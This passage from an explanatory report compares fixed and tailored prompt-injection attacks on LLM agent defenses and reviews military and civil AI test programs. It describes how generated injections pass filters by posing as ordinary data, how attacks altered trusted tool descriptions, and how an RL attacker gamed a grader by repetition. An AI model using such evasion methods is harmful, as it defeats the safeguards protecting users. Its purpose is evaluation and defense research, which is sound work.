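| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% | 59% |
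| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 58% |

Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search attack raised it to 96%. With Spotlighting added to Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from 1% to 99%. Spotlighting contributed little to the 1% figure, however, because the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without it. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack. On a third model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no added defense, so it could not be used to compare defenses, while search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. A low attack success rate on a fixed test set may therefore reflect the underlying model rather than the defense.

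On both models in the table, search attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71% on Gemini and 64% on Meta-SecAlign. But PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed. Nasr and colleagues think it is unclear whether such filters would keep their advantage if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

Tailoring involves knowing how a defense works and getting feedback from it, and the results for MELON help separate the two. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack reached a 76% success rate without any description of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of the method. Most of the success came from repeated attempts against the live defense.

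The study doesn't show that every kind of defense fails. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make the agent settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. *AutoDojo* includes one such defense, CaMeL, and its attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any of five models. However, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed only 26% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 67% without it. With ROPE, which blocks sensitive actions whose details come from untrusted text, the same agent completed 60% of these tasks, and attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time.

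### People against search

The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29, while search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and search had one run. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs, so restarting the search would probably have helped. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and search beat the other two. One search run therefore did about as well as one strong human attacker, but much worse than all the participants together.

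The search attack also relied on a 2025 model. AI agents have since written better attack programs, as the Claudini experiments showed, so the 69% figure is probably out of date.

Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting and 28.8% against no defense. Spotlighting probably didn't make the agent that much weaker. The competition gave prizes for the shortest successful attack, so people who had found one kept submitting shorter versions. By contrast, the share of successful submissions against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded to 0.0%, even though participants eventually beat every challenge.

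### When a tailored attack is the weaker one

*AutoDojo* automates tailoring with a language model, which receives a ranked list of earlier attempts, guesses what kind of defense is active and writes a new injection. The model gets just six rounds, and its only feedback is how often each attempt succeeded. The table shows results for an agent using GPT-4o-mini, with AgentDojo's fixed attack for comparison.

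| Defense | Fixed attack | Generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The generated attacks did much better than the fixed ones against the three filters that had stopped most of the fixed attacks. These filters look for text that reads like an instruction, but the generated injections could pass as ordinary data. Against weak defenses, the generated attacks did slightly worse than the fixed ones. *AutoDojo* explains that a blunt command works better when nothing filters it out.

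The benchmark's rule that each search must return a new text also contributed. Each search started from existing attacks, including the fixed one, but couldn't return one of them even if it worked better, because the team wanted to measure what generation adds. A real attacker could choose the better attack for each target, so the success rate against the undefended agent is at least 58.6%, not 52.4%. AutoAttack avoids this problem by counting a picture as broken if any of its attacks succeeds.

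Giving the attacker more information didn't help either. When the team supplied PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each attempt had failed, success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacking model's texts became more focused on getting past the detector and worse at steering the agent. An attack must evade the detector and still have its intended effect on the target, as with Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector for images.

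The average also depends on the mix of tasks. With PIGuard, generated attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details. Only 24 of the 389 test cases left the choice of action to a document, so the success rate against an agent that mostly gets such requests may be much higher than the average.

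A defense-aware attack can even do worse than a fixed set in every comparison. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) proposed a defense that limits an agent's actions based on the user's request and on how similar tasks normally go. For example, it may interrupt an agent that makes unusually many tool calls or restrict who can receive an email. They tested it on telecom tasks against a fixed set of attacks, an attack written by hand for RATION, and two automated attacks that could run the agent up to 200 times per task.

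| Attack | No defense | RATION | RATION with protected tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written for RATION | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The hand-written attack was weak even against an undefended agent. It was a single prompt, and nobody revised it after seeing it fail. Du and colleagues suggest that the fixed set may have done better because an automated attacker had already improved it against another agent. If they had stopped at the hand-written attack, they could have reported an "adaptive" success rate of 0.6%, about a tenth of the fixed set's rate.

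Both automated attacks did better, but every success against RATION came from altering the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do. The threat model treats these descriptions as trusted, so altering them is the text equivalent of exceeding ε. These successes therefore don't refute Du and colleagues' claim, though they matter to anyone whose tools come from outsiders. The last column shows the results after the team restored the original descriptions before each run and optimized both attacks again.

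Du and colleagues also ran the attacks optimized for RATION against other defenses, without adapting the attacks again. For those defenses, the attacks were in effect another static test set, and Du and colleagues warn that the results may understate how vulnerable the defenses are.

The choice of fixed test set can matter more than whether the attacks are tailored. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* covers detectors that inspect pages, guards that check each proposed action, and warnings added to the agent's prompt. The next table gives results for four of these defenses on an agent that reads screenshots and page elements. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as downloading a file, before the defense intervenes.

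| Defense | Older fixed pop-ups | New fixed pop-ups | Tailored pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | not run |
| WARD-0.8B (detector) | 0.0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (action guard) | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

The older pop-ups openly stated the malicious request. The new ones looked like ordinary notices, and the harmful destination appeared only in the page's code. For three of the four defenses, most of the increase came from switching to the new fixed set, and tailoring added at most seven points. SnapGuard was the exception because it had flagged most of the new pages for plain borders in the screenshots, so its good score was partly accidental. Across all eleven defenses tested on this kind of agent, tailored pop-ups succeeded 92% of the time on average.

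The team then retrained WARD-2B on the new attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 87.0% to zero, but the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. It had apparently learned to recognize pop-ups of this style, whether or not they were malicious.

### One attempt or fifteen

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an attacker can often try again, so developers now report how often an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a system card passage with these rates for a prompt injection benchmark. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, the rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 2.6% for Claude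 Mythos 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The table compares this formula with published figures. The Opus 4.5 results come from an earlier test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

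| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The published figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on each of 100 cases, while another always fails on one case and never on the other 99. Both have a 1% failure rate when the attacker gets one attempt per case. With 15 attempts per case, the first model's rate rises to about 14%, while the second's stays at 1%. We therefore can't infer from the one-attempt rate how well a model withstands a persistent attacker.

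The success rate for a single attempt is the relevant figure if, say, an attacker can send only one email to one agent. Someone who can plant text on many pages gets many more chances, and the success rate may keep rising well beyond 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

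Anthropic tested its browser extension by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, but it reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts could be far higher. It would be 76% if every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, and lower by an unknown amount if the chances varied across environments.

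An attacker who makes more attempts doesn't necessarily adapt between them. Fifteen attacks drawn from a fixed pool are probably less dangerous than fifteen tries by someone who studies each failure. TechFeed describes the Opus 5 benchmark as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which suggests a fixed pool. Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes, and it replaced an older one on which Claude models had become nearly impossible to tell apart.

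Tests with adaptive attackers also show large improvements. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports a further improvement against prompt injection. The near-total failures of 2025 therefore should not be taken as estimates for current models, but a strong result still applies only to the attackers in the test.

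### No cheap baseline, and unreliable graders

For images, running AutoAttack on an adversarially trained network usually gives a result close to the best known. Language models have no equivalent. GCG, a gradient attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), while AutoAttack needs at most about 9,700 passes per image. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that rewrite the text directly.

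A shorter search can miss many attacks that would succeed. *AutoDojo*'s six-round attack succeeded 4.6% of the time against the PIGuard filter on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, and the six-round attack had to find one text that worked for several user requests. But the longer search also had up to 800 queries per case and could see the filter's confidence scores.

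The lack of a strong attack that needs little compute also makes it harder to build defenses. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on weak or precomputed attacks doesn't generalize, and they see the failures of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign as examples of this problem. Adversarial training, which runs a new attack at every training step, is feasible for small image classifiers, but it would be impractical for a large language model at 256,000 queries per example.

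Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder. A tester can compare an image classifier's answer with the true label, but another model often decides whether the answer to a jailbreak is harmful, and an attack can fool that model as well. In the tests of StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was not evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

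An agent's actions are easier to check, because they leave records. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* determines success from page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, without a model as judge. The measured success rate still depends on the criterion. On the older pop-ups, a judge model found that the undefended agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 98.8% of runs, but it completed the attacker's goal in 35.1%. Automatic checks of actions can also go wrong, and human judges had to settle disputed results in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran.

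A faulty grader can make a defense look weaker as well as stronger. Unlike a successful attack on an image classifier, an apparent jailbreak may be a grading error, so testers have to read the answers before concluding that a defense has failed.

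## What do military and civil test programs require today?

The people who run test and evaluation programs have practical reasons to want the same attacks every time. A program has to support a decision, such as whether an army should accept a drone that recognizes vehicles on its own, while a research team can spend weeks attacking one defense and publish whatever it finds.

Military and civil test programs need results that vendors will accept and that compare bidders fairly. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) proposes that government act as an "honest broker" for AI tools in cybersecurity. Officials would set the standards and host "bake-off" events, and companies could submit tools for automatic evaluation. Tailored attacks fit this plan poorly because one bidder may face a more skilled attacker than another.

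Programs also have to repeat their tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers can't easily generalize from particular tests, because AI systems change configuration quickly and models are sensitive to small changes in input. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), a set of slides from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), recommends continuing to test systems in the field because software changes continually and adversaries "will adapt to target system weaknesses". Programs therefore have reason to automate their tests, so that they can afford to repeat them after every update, and to keep changing them as adversaries adapt.

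Auditors need to reconstruct what testers did. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore recommends detailed records of procedures, data and results, for "traceability, reproducibility, and accountability". Testers can follow this recommendation more easily when they run a fixed list of attacks than when an expert improvises.

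Government testers are rarely attack researchers, and they usually work for a different organization from the one that built the model. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that this separation makes many research methods inadequate for defense purchases. For example, a tester without the model's weights can't run a white-box attack. Expert time has also become scarcer since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

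### GARD used published attacks only

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) explicitly chose between known and new attacks in its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). The four-year program paid research teams to build defenses and another team to build a test bed for them. No organization could do both, which kept the designers of a defense from grading it.

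GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks", and developing new ones was out of scope for the research teams. The government would choose a set of published attacks at the start and revise it before each evaluation. The test bed team would add new attacks as other researchers published them, and adapt them to the evaluation scenario, for example to the physical world or to black-box access.

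This tailors the attacks to the scenario rather than to the defense. The rule allowed techniques such as BPDA and EOT because they were already in the literature. But BPDA requires someone to choose a suitable stand-in for each defense, and the call did not ask the evaluators to study each defense and design an attack for it.

DARPA planned to judge the defenses by two ratios:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

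N is the accuracy of an undefended system without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. M is the accuracy of the new defense under attack, and B is that of an existing defense, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The first ratio is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The second compares that recovery with the existing defense's.

Suppose an attack cuts the undefended system's accuracy from 90% to 10%, while the existing defense keeps it at 38% and the new one at 70%. The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 points lost, a ratio of 0.75, and 2.1 times the 28 points that the existing defense recovers. These ratios would meet DARPA's second-phase targets for images, 0.7 and 2. If a tailored attack then cuts accuracy under the new defense to 30%, the ratios fall to 0.25 and 0.7. The new defense now misses even the first-phase targets of 0.3 and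 1.3 and is worse than the one it was meant to replace. The formulas are reasonable, but the score depends on the strength of the attack used in M.

GARD's third-phase targets for images were 0.95 and 3. Results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 suggest how ambitious the ratio of 3 was. An undefended network has almost no accuracy at that setting, while the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04%. Three times that would be an impossible 132%. The leading RobustBench network of April 2026, at 73.71%, reaches a ratio of about 1.7. The comparison is only illustrative, because GARD called for larger datasets and different scenarios. Still, if a team had reported meeting such a target, evaluators would have had good reason to suspect that the attack was too weak.

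In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the program's test bed, datasets and tools to the public. The test bed, Armory, runs "repeatable evaluations" (Executive Gov, 2021) with attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. With the release, DARPA also wanted to help developers learn "how to avoid common mistakes that detract from their defense's robustness". Bruce Draper, the program's manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that techniques for defending trained models were "brand new" (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

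DARPA scheduled GARD to end in late 2023. A deprecation notice on the original Armory repository now reserves it for GARD participants, and Ecosyste.ms' *ARMORY Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Test Bed* shows no changes to the repository for more than two years. This is a problem for any program that wants repeatable tests over the life of a weapon system, because the test software needs maintenance for that long.

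### A toolbox for testers

CDAO's slides also describe the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program to provide compatible software for testing many kinds of models. Its tool for adversarial attacks is HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM Research built HEART on the same library that Armory uses.

IBM Research's *Introduction to HEART* describes HEART as a curated "essential subset" of the larger library, with guides, examples and an application for people who write little code. HEART also follows MAITE, a set of shared formats that lets JATIC's tools work together. IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* illustrates the intended user with a fictional tester, Amelia, who discovers JATIC and HEART while researching how to protect a model from attacks.

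The attacks in HEART's documentation include PGD and adversarial patches, which an attacker can print and place in a scene. The IBM Research glossary also defines a standard accuracy measure for object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture. Military programs often need to test such detectors, but AutoAttack isn't suited to them because it tries to change a single label for the whole picture. Someone attacking a detector may want to make one truck disappear and leave everything else unchanged.

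Unlike AutoAttack, HEART is a toolbox whose users have to choose the attacks and settings. Two testers who both report "accuracy under PGD" may have run attacks of very different strength, as the results for logit squeezing showed. HEART attaches metadata to its assessments, which can help another team repeat a test but doesn't ensure that the test was strong.

### What the Pentagon's rules ask for

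The main binding document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks how well a system works in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. Live fire tests must "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The manual uses "evasion" to mean deceiving an AI system, and adversarial examples are one way to do this.

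The manual doesn't name a standard suite or call for attacks tailored to each defense. It also sets no minimum strength for the attacks, so a tester could run a one-step attack and claim to have included evasion. Testers must automate their work, including security testing, "to the maximum extent possible", which favors standard tools without requiring any particular one.

As issued, the manual doesn't cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which the department planned to add once test procedures had matured. It therefore excludes AI agents built on language models, where the gap between fixed and tailored attacks has been especially large.

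Two of the manual's other provisions bear directly on attacks. The first requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developer, and allows them to make it more comprehensive over time. Withholding the data stops a developer from training on it, but a developer who knows that the testers will run AutoAttack can still design a defense that resists AutoAttack on any picture. To prevent this, testers would also have to keep some of the attacks secret.

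The second provision requires test organizations to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's models, including "architectures and trained parameters". The stated purpose is to let testers check the developer's performance results, but white-box attacks need the same access. Without such terms, testers may have to rely on black-box attacks, which can make a model seem much more robust than it is.

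The department's guidebook for autonomous systems comes closer to calling for tailored attacks, but it is not a directive. It recommends regular vulnerability tests with "diverse attack vectors, adapting as system insights evolve". It also recommends that dedicated red teams, which play the part of the enemy, keep trying to make a system fail after the military has accepted it. According to the guidebook, testers may guess wrongly about how an adversary will behave, and repeated attacks cost money and wear out equipment. Its advice to keep reproducible records applies to these tests as well, but it doesn't explain how a test can both adapt and be reproducible.

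Tradewind AI's responsible AI checklist, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, is much less specific. It asks whether the team has tested the system for robustness against "perturbations (natural and adversarial)" and "adversarial attack". The designers of almost every broken defense in the research literature would have answered yes, because they had attacked their own defense and it had survived.

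Different levels of testing may need different attacks. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes tests of an AI model, tests of the larger system, and operational tests, which take place in a realistic environment "against realistic adversaries". A standard suite fits best at the model level, where testers can run it after every update. Operational tests may need tailored attacks, because a realistic adversary would study the particular system first.

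Testers also have to decide how much to assume this adversary knows. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, expects the service to depend on cyber defenses that deny attackers access to data and queries. Conventional security is worth having, and the department issued another manual for cyber testing in March 2026 (Jamison, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, 2026). But testers who assume these defenses will hold learn little about what happens when the weights leak. Kerckhoffs' principle suggests also testing with full access and treating secrecy as an extra layer of protection.

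The National Academies study also describes a useful test of a monitoring system, in which testers make the AI model fail with a simulated backdoor attack and check whether the monitor detects the failure. Testers already know the right answer, as they do with the planted adversarial examples of Zimmermann and colleagues.

### SABER sends in a red team

DARPA's newer program centers on attackers who develop new methods. The agency announced it on January 29, 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*), and issued the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), in March.

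DARPA's SABER program (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*) starts from a concern that laboratory attacks can exaggerate the danger. Researchers often give themselves the model's weights and exact control over its inputs. An enemy would first have to steal the weights, and would have to affect the inputs through a camera in bad weather. An attack with unrealistic access can therefore make a system look less safe than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look safer. According to DARPA's program page, the operational risks "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, told DARPA that no well-developed capability exists to assess AI systems already on the battlefield.

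The plan has two nine-month exercises, one with self-driving ground vehicles and one with drones. The red team tries to slow the vehicles on the way to their goal and to make the drones fail their missions. It receives no passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance. Each exercise has four week-long experiments:

- In month 1, the red team uses only existing tools and methods, which gives a baseline.
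- In months 3, 6 and 9, it also uses tools that the program's researchers have developed or adapted.

This design could show how much a fixed set of attacks misses, because the red team attacks the same kind of system first with existing tools and then with new ones. DARPA's main measure of success makes that harder to see, however:

$$\mathrm{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

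P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the θ's are weights that reflect what matters in the exercise. The target is a 40% increase over the baseline by month 9.

Suppose the three weights are equal. In the first experiment, the system keeps 90% of its performance, and time and cost are both 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the score is 1.43. If the red team then halves the time and cost but does no more damage, the average falls to 0.5 and the score rises to 2.0, exactly 40% higher. Cheaper and faster attacks matter in a war, but DARPA would have to report P separately to learn how much the existing tools had missed.

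Proposals were due in May 2025 and the program lasts 24 months, so on that schedule it can't finish before May 2027. It covers AI that interprets sensor data, not generative AI.

In one of DARPA's examples, an attacker breaks into the data store that a military uses to retrain its models and adds data that makes a model fail in one environment while still performing well on test ranges. A standard suite run at the test range would probably miss this failure, and so would a tailored attack that searched only for small changes to pictures from the range.

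### Objects and sensors

GARD's plan called for at least one physical-world scenario in each phase because some defenses only handle changes made to a digital file. AutoAttack makes that kind of change, to the pixel values in a digital image, while a physical attacker has to act before the picture is taken, for example by putting stickers on a street sign.

A patch also breaks the usual perturbation bound because it can completely change the small part of the picture it covers, so a robustness claim at 8/255 doesn't apply to it. But the attacker's task is harder in another way, because one printed patch has to keep working as the camera moves, while AutoAttack can compute a different change for every picture. SABER's call lists viewing angle, lighting, weather and glare among the obstacles, and suggests glare-resistant printing materials as a research topic. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence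 for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) encourages teams to include specialists in physical security, computer vision and robotics.

GARD's public tools include a dataset of real-world patch attacks, Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText. It is useful for comparing detectors under realistic conditions, but its patches are fixed, so it can't be used to test a new detector against a patch optimized for that detector.

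SABER's ground vehicles will probably carry thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as well as ordinary cameras. An attacker might use radio or light signals to interfere with several of these sensors at once. A suite that alters pixel values can't test this, however strong its search is, because the threat model is different.

### Civil tests and laws

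The clearest civil comparison of known and new attacks is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published in January 2025. The institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied prompt injection against an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested the agent on AgentDojo, then developed new attacks with its British counterpart. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

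The model is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the 70-point gap appeared on the same system in one study, and a buyer who saw only the first figure would have badly misjudged the risk. The institute concluded that such evaluations need to adapt as systems become resistant to known attacks.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives testers and developers common names for attacks and defenses, which makes results easier to compare. It is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a test procedure.

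Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"). The article doesn't specify which attacks to test or set a pass mark, though it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider could therefore use either a standard suite or a tailored attack to try to show compliance.

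The Act is more explicit about the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, their providers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" and also conduct and document "adversarial testing". Providers must therefore use a repeatable method and deliberately try to make the model fail, but they don't have to design an attack for its particular safeguards.

Of the programs and rules in the table, only SABER and the agent-hijacking study compare known attacks with newly developed ones, which lets testers measure what the known attacks miss.

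| Program or rule | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | Operative words or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Yes, with periodic updates | Not required | "rely exclusively on published attacks" |
| HEART | A toolbox, not a suite | Left to the user | "essential subset of adversarial robustness methods" |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | None named | Not required | "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction" |
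| Autonomous systems guidebook | None named | Encouraged | "adapting as system insights evolve" |
| Responsible AI checklist | None named | Not required | "adversarial attack" |
| SABER | Yes, as a baseline | Yes | Existing tools in month 1, new ones added later |
| US agent-hijacking study | Yes, as a baseline | Yes | Existing attacks, then newly developed ones |
| NIST taxonomy | No | No | Common terms for attacks and defenses |
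| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None named | Not required | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Standardized methods, none named | Adversarial testing, not necessarily tailored | "standardised protocols and tools" |

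## How can a tailored attack be made a repeatable test?

Evaluators can more easily both tailor an attack to each system and keep the test reproducible once they decide which part of the attack they need to repeat.

### Output, procedure and verdict

The output of a tailored attack is a set of altered inputs. If the attackers save them, anyone with the same model can rerun them in minutes and see whether the model still fails. The procedure is how the attackers found those inputs: their access to the model, skills, time, computation, and rule for stopping. The verdict is the program's conclusion, for example that robust accuracy is below the required 50%. A verdict is repeatable if another competent team with the same access and budget would reach it, even with a different attack.

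A verdict on a defense can be repeatable even when the attack is not. Two teams used different methods to attack the defense "Ensemble everything everywhere", and Zhang and colleagues report similar results, 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A program that required 50%, or even 20%, accuracy would have rejected the defense after either attack, but with a 12% requirement the decision would have depended on which team ran the attack.

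The procedure also includes scoring rules. The original evaluation of this defense attacked only the pictures the defense had classified correctly. Zhang's team attacked every picture, because the defense is random and may get a picture right on one try and wrong on the next.

Saved inputs are useful mainly when an attack succeeds. If the attack fails, rerunning them cannot prove the model robust, and the program has only a record of what the attackers tried. Good records of the procedure therefore matter most for systems that pass, since those are the ones a buyer will use.

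### A bug in a tailored attack

The first published attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" broke its own rules. It ran in several stages, each starting from the pictures that the previous stage had produced. The code should have kept every picture within ε of the original, x₀. Instead, it measured each stage's change from the output of the stage before:

$$\|x_j - x_{j-1}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for each stage } j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|x_k - x_0\|_\infty \le k\varepsilon$$

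Suppose a color value starts at 100 and ε is 8. The first stage may raise it to 108, the second to 116, and the tenth to 180. Each stage stays within the limit as the code measures it, but the total change is ten times the limit. Zhang and colleagues report a tenfold error in their first version. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug, and the corrected attack still broke the defense.

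For the corrected version, the team split the work between two programs. The first runs the attack and saves the final pictures to disk. The second loads those pictures, the original data and the original defense, and measures the result without using anything else from the attack. It takes its reference point from the dataset, so the attack's error about where a picture started can't affect the measurement.

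The check has to come at the end of the run, because an earlier check would have rejected a valid attack. The second team's attack exceeded the limit of ε at first, allowing changes of 3ε for the first 30% of its steps and 2ε for the next 30%, before returning to ε for the rest.

A separate script can also catch other errors. In the tests of SODEF, AutoAttack returned many unaltered pictures, which a script would have caught by comparing them with the originals. For a language model agent, the script can check which text the attack changed. This would flag attacks like those on RATION that altered trusted tool descriptions. But no such script can detect that an attack is too weak, because a weak attack produces legal pictures that don't fool the model.

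### One attack in two libraries

Standard attacks have a similar problem, because a name like Auto-PGD can refer to several programs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that tests 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

AttackBench gives every attack the same total budget of forward and backward passes through the network and keeps the best altered picture each attack finds. It then plots the network's accuracy under each attack at every perturbation size. A second curve shows the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size. The closer an attack's curve is to this one, the higher its "optimality", which reaches 100% when the two curves coincide.

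On CIFAR-10, AdvLib's implementation of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mishandled class labels. These scores are relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, so even 100% would not prove that an attack finds every adversarial example.

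This matters for military testing because both Armory and HEART build on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The library may have improved since the benchmark, but testers can't assume that. As a precaution, they can run the suite on a network with a well-established result before running it on the system under test. AutoAttack should leave the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.04% accuracy. If a tester's copy leaves 50%, something is wrong with the copy or its settings.

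### How security laboratories rate an attack

Laboratories that evaluate products such as smartcards also have to turn expert attacks into comparable results. Many follow the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), an international manual. At the lowest level of its vulnerability analysis, an evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses. At higher levels, the evaluator studies the product's design documents and looks for new weaknesses.

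The evaluator rates a successful attack by adding points for five factors. The next table applies these factors to a hypothetical attack on a drone's image classifier.

| Factor | Range of points | Secret weights | Leaked weights | Leaked weights and a published attack program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 (three weeks) | 4 | 0 |
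| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 (expert) | 6 | 3 (proficient) |
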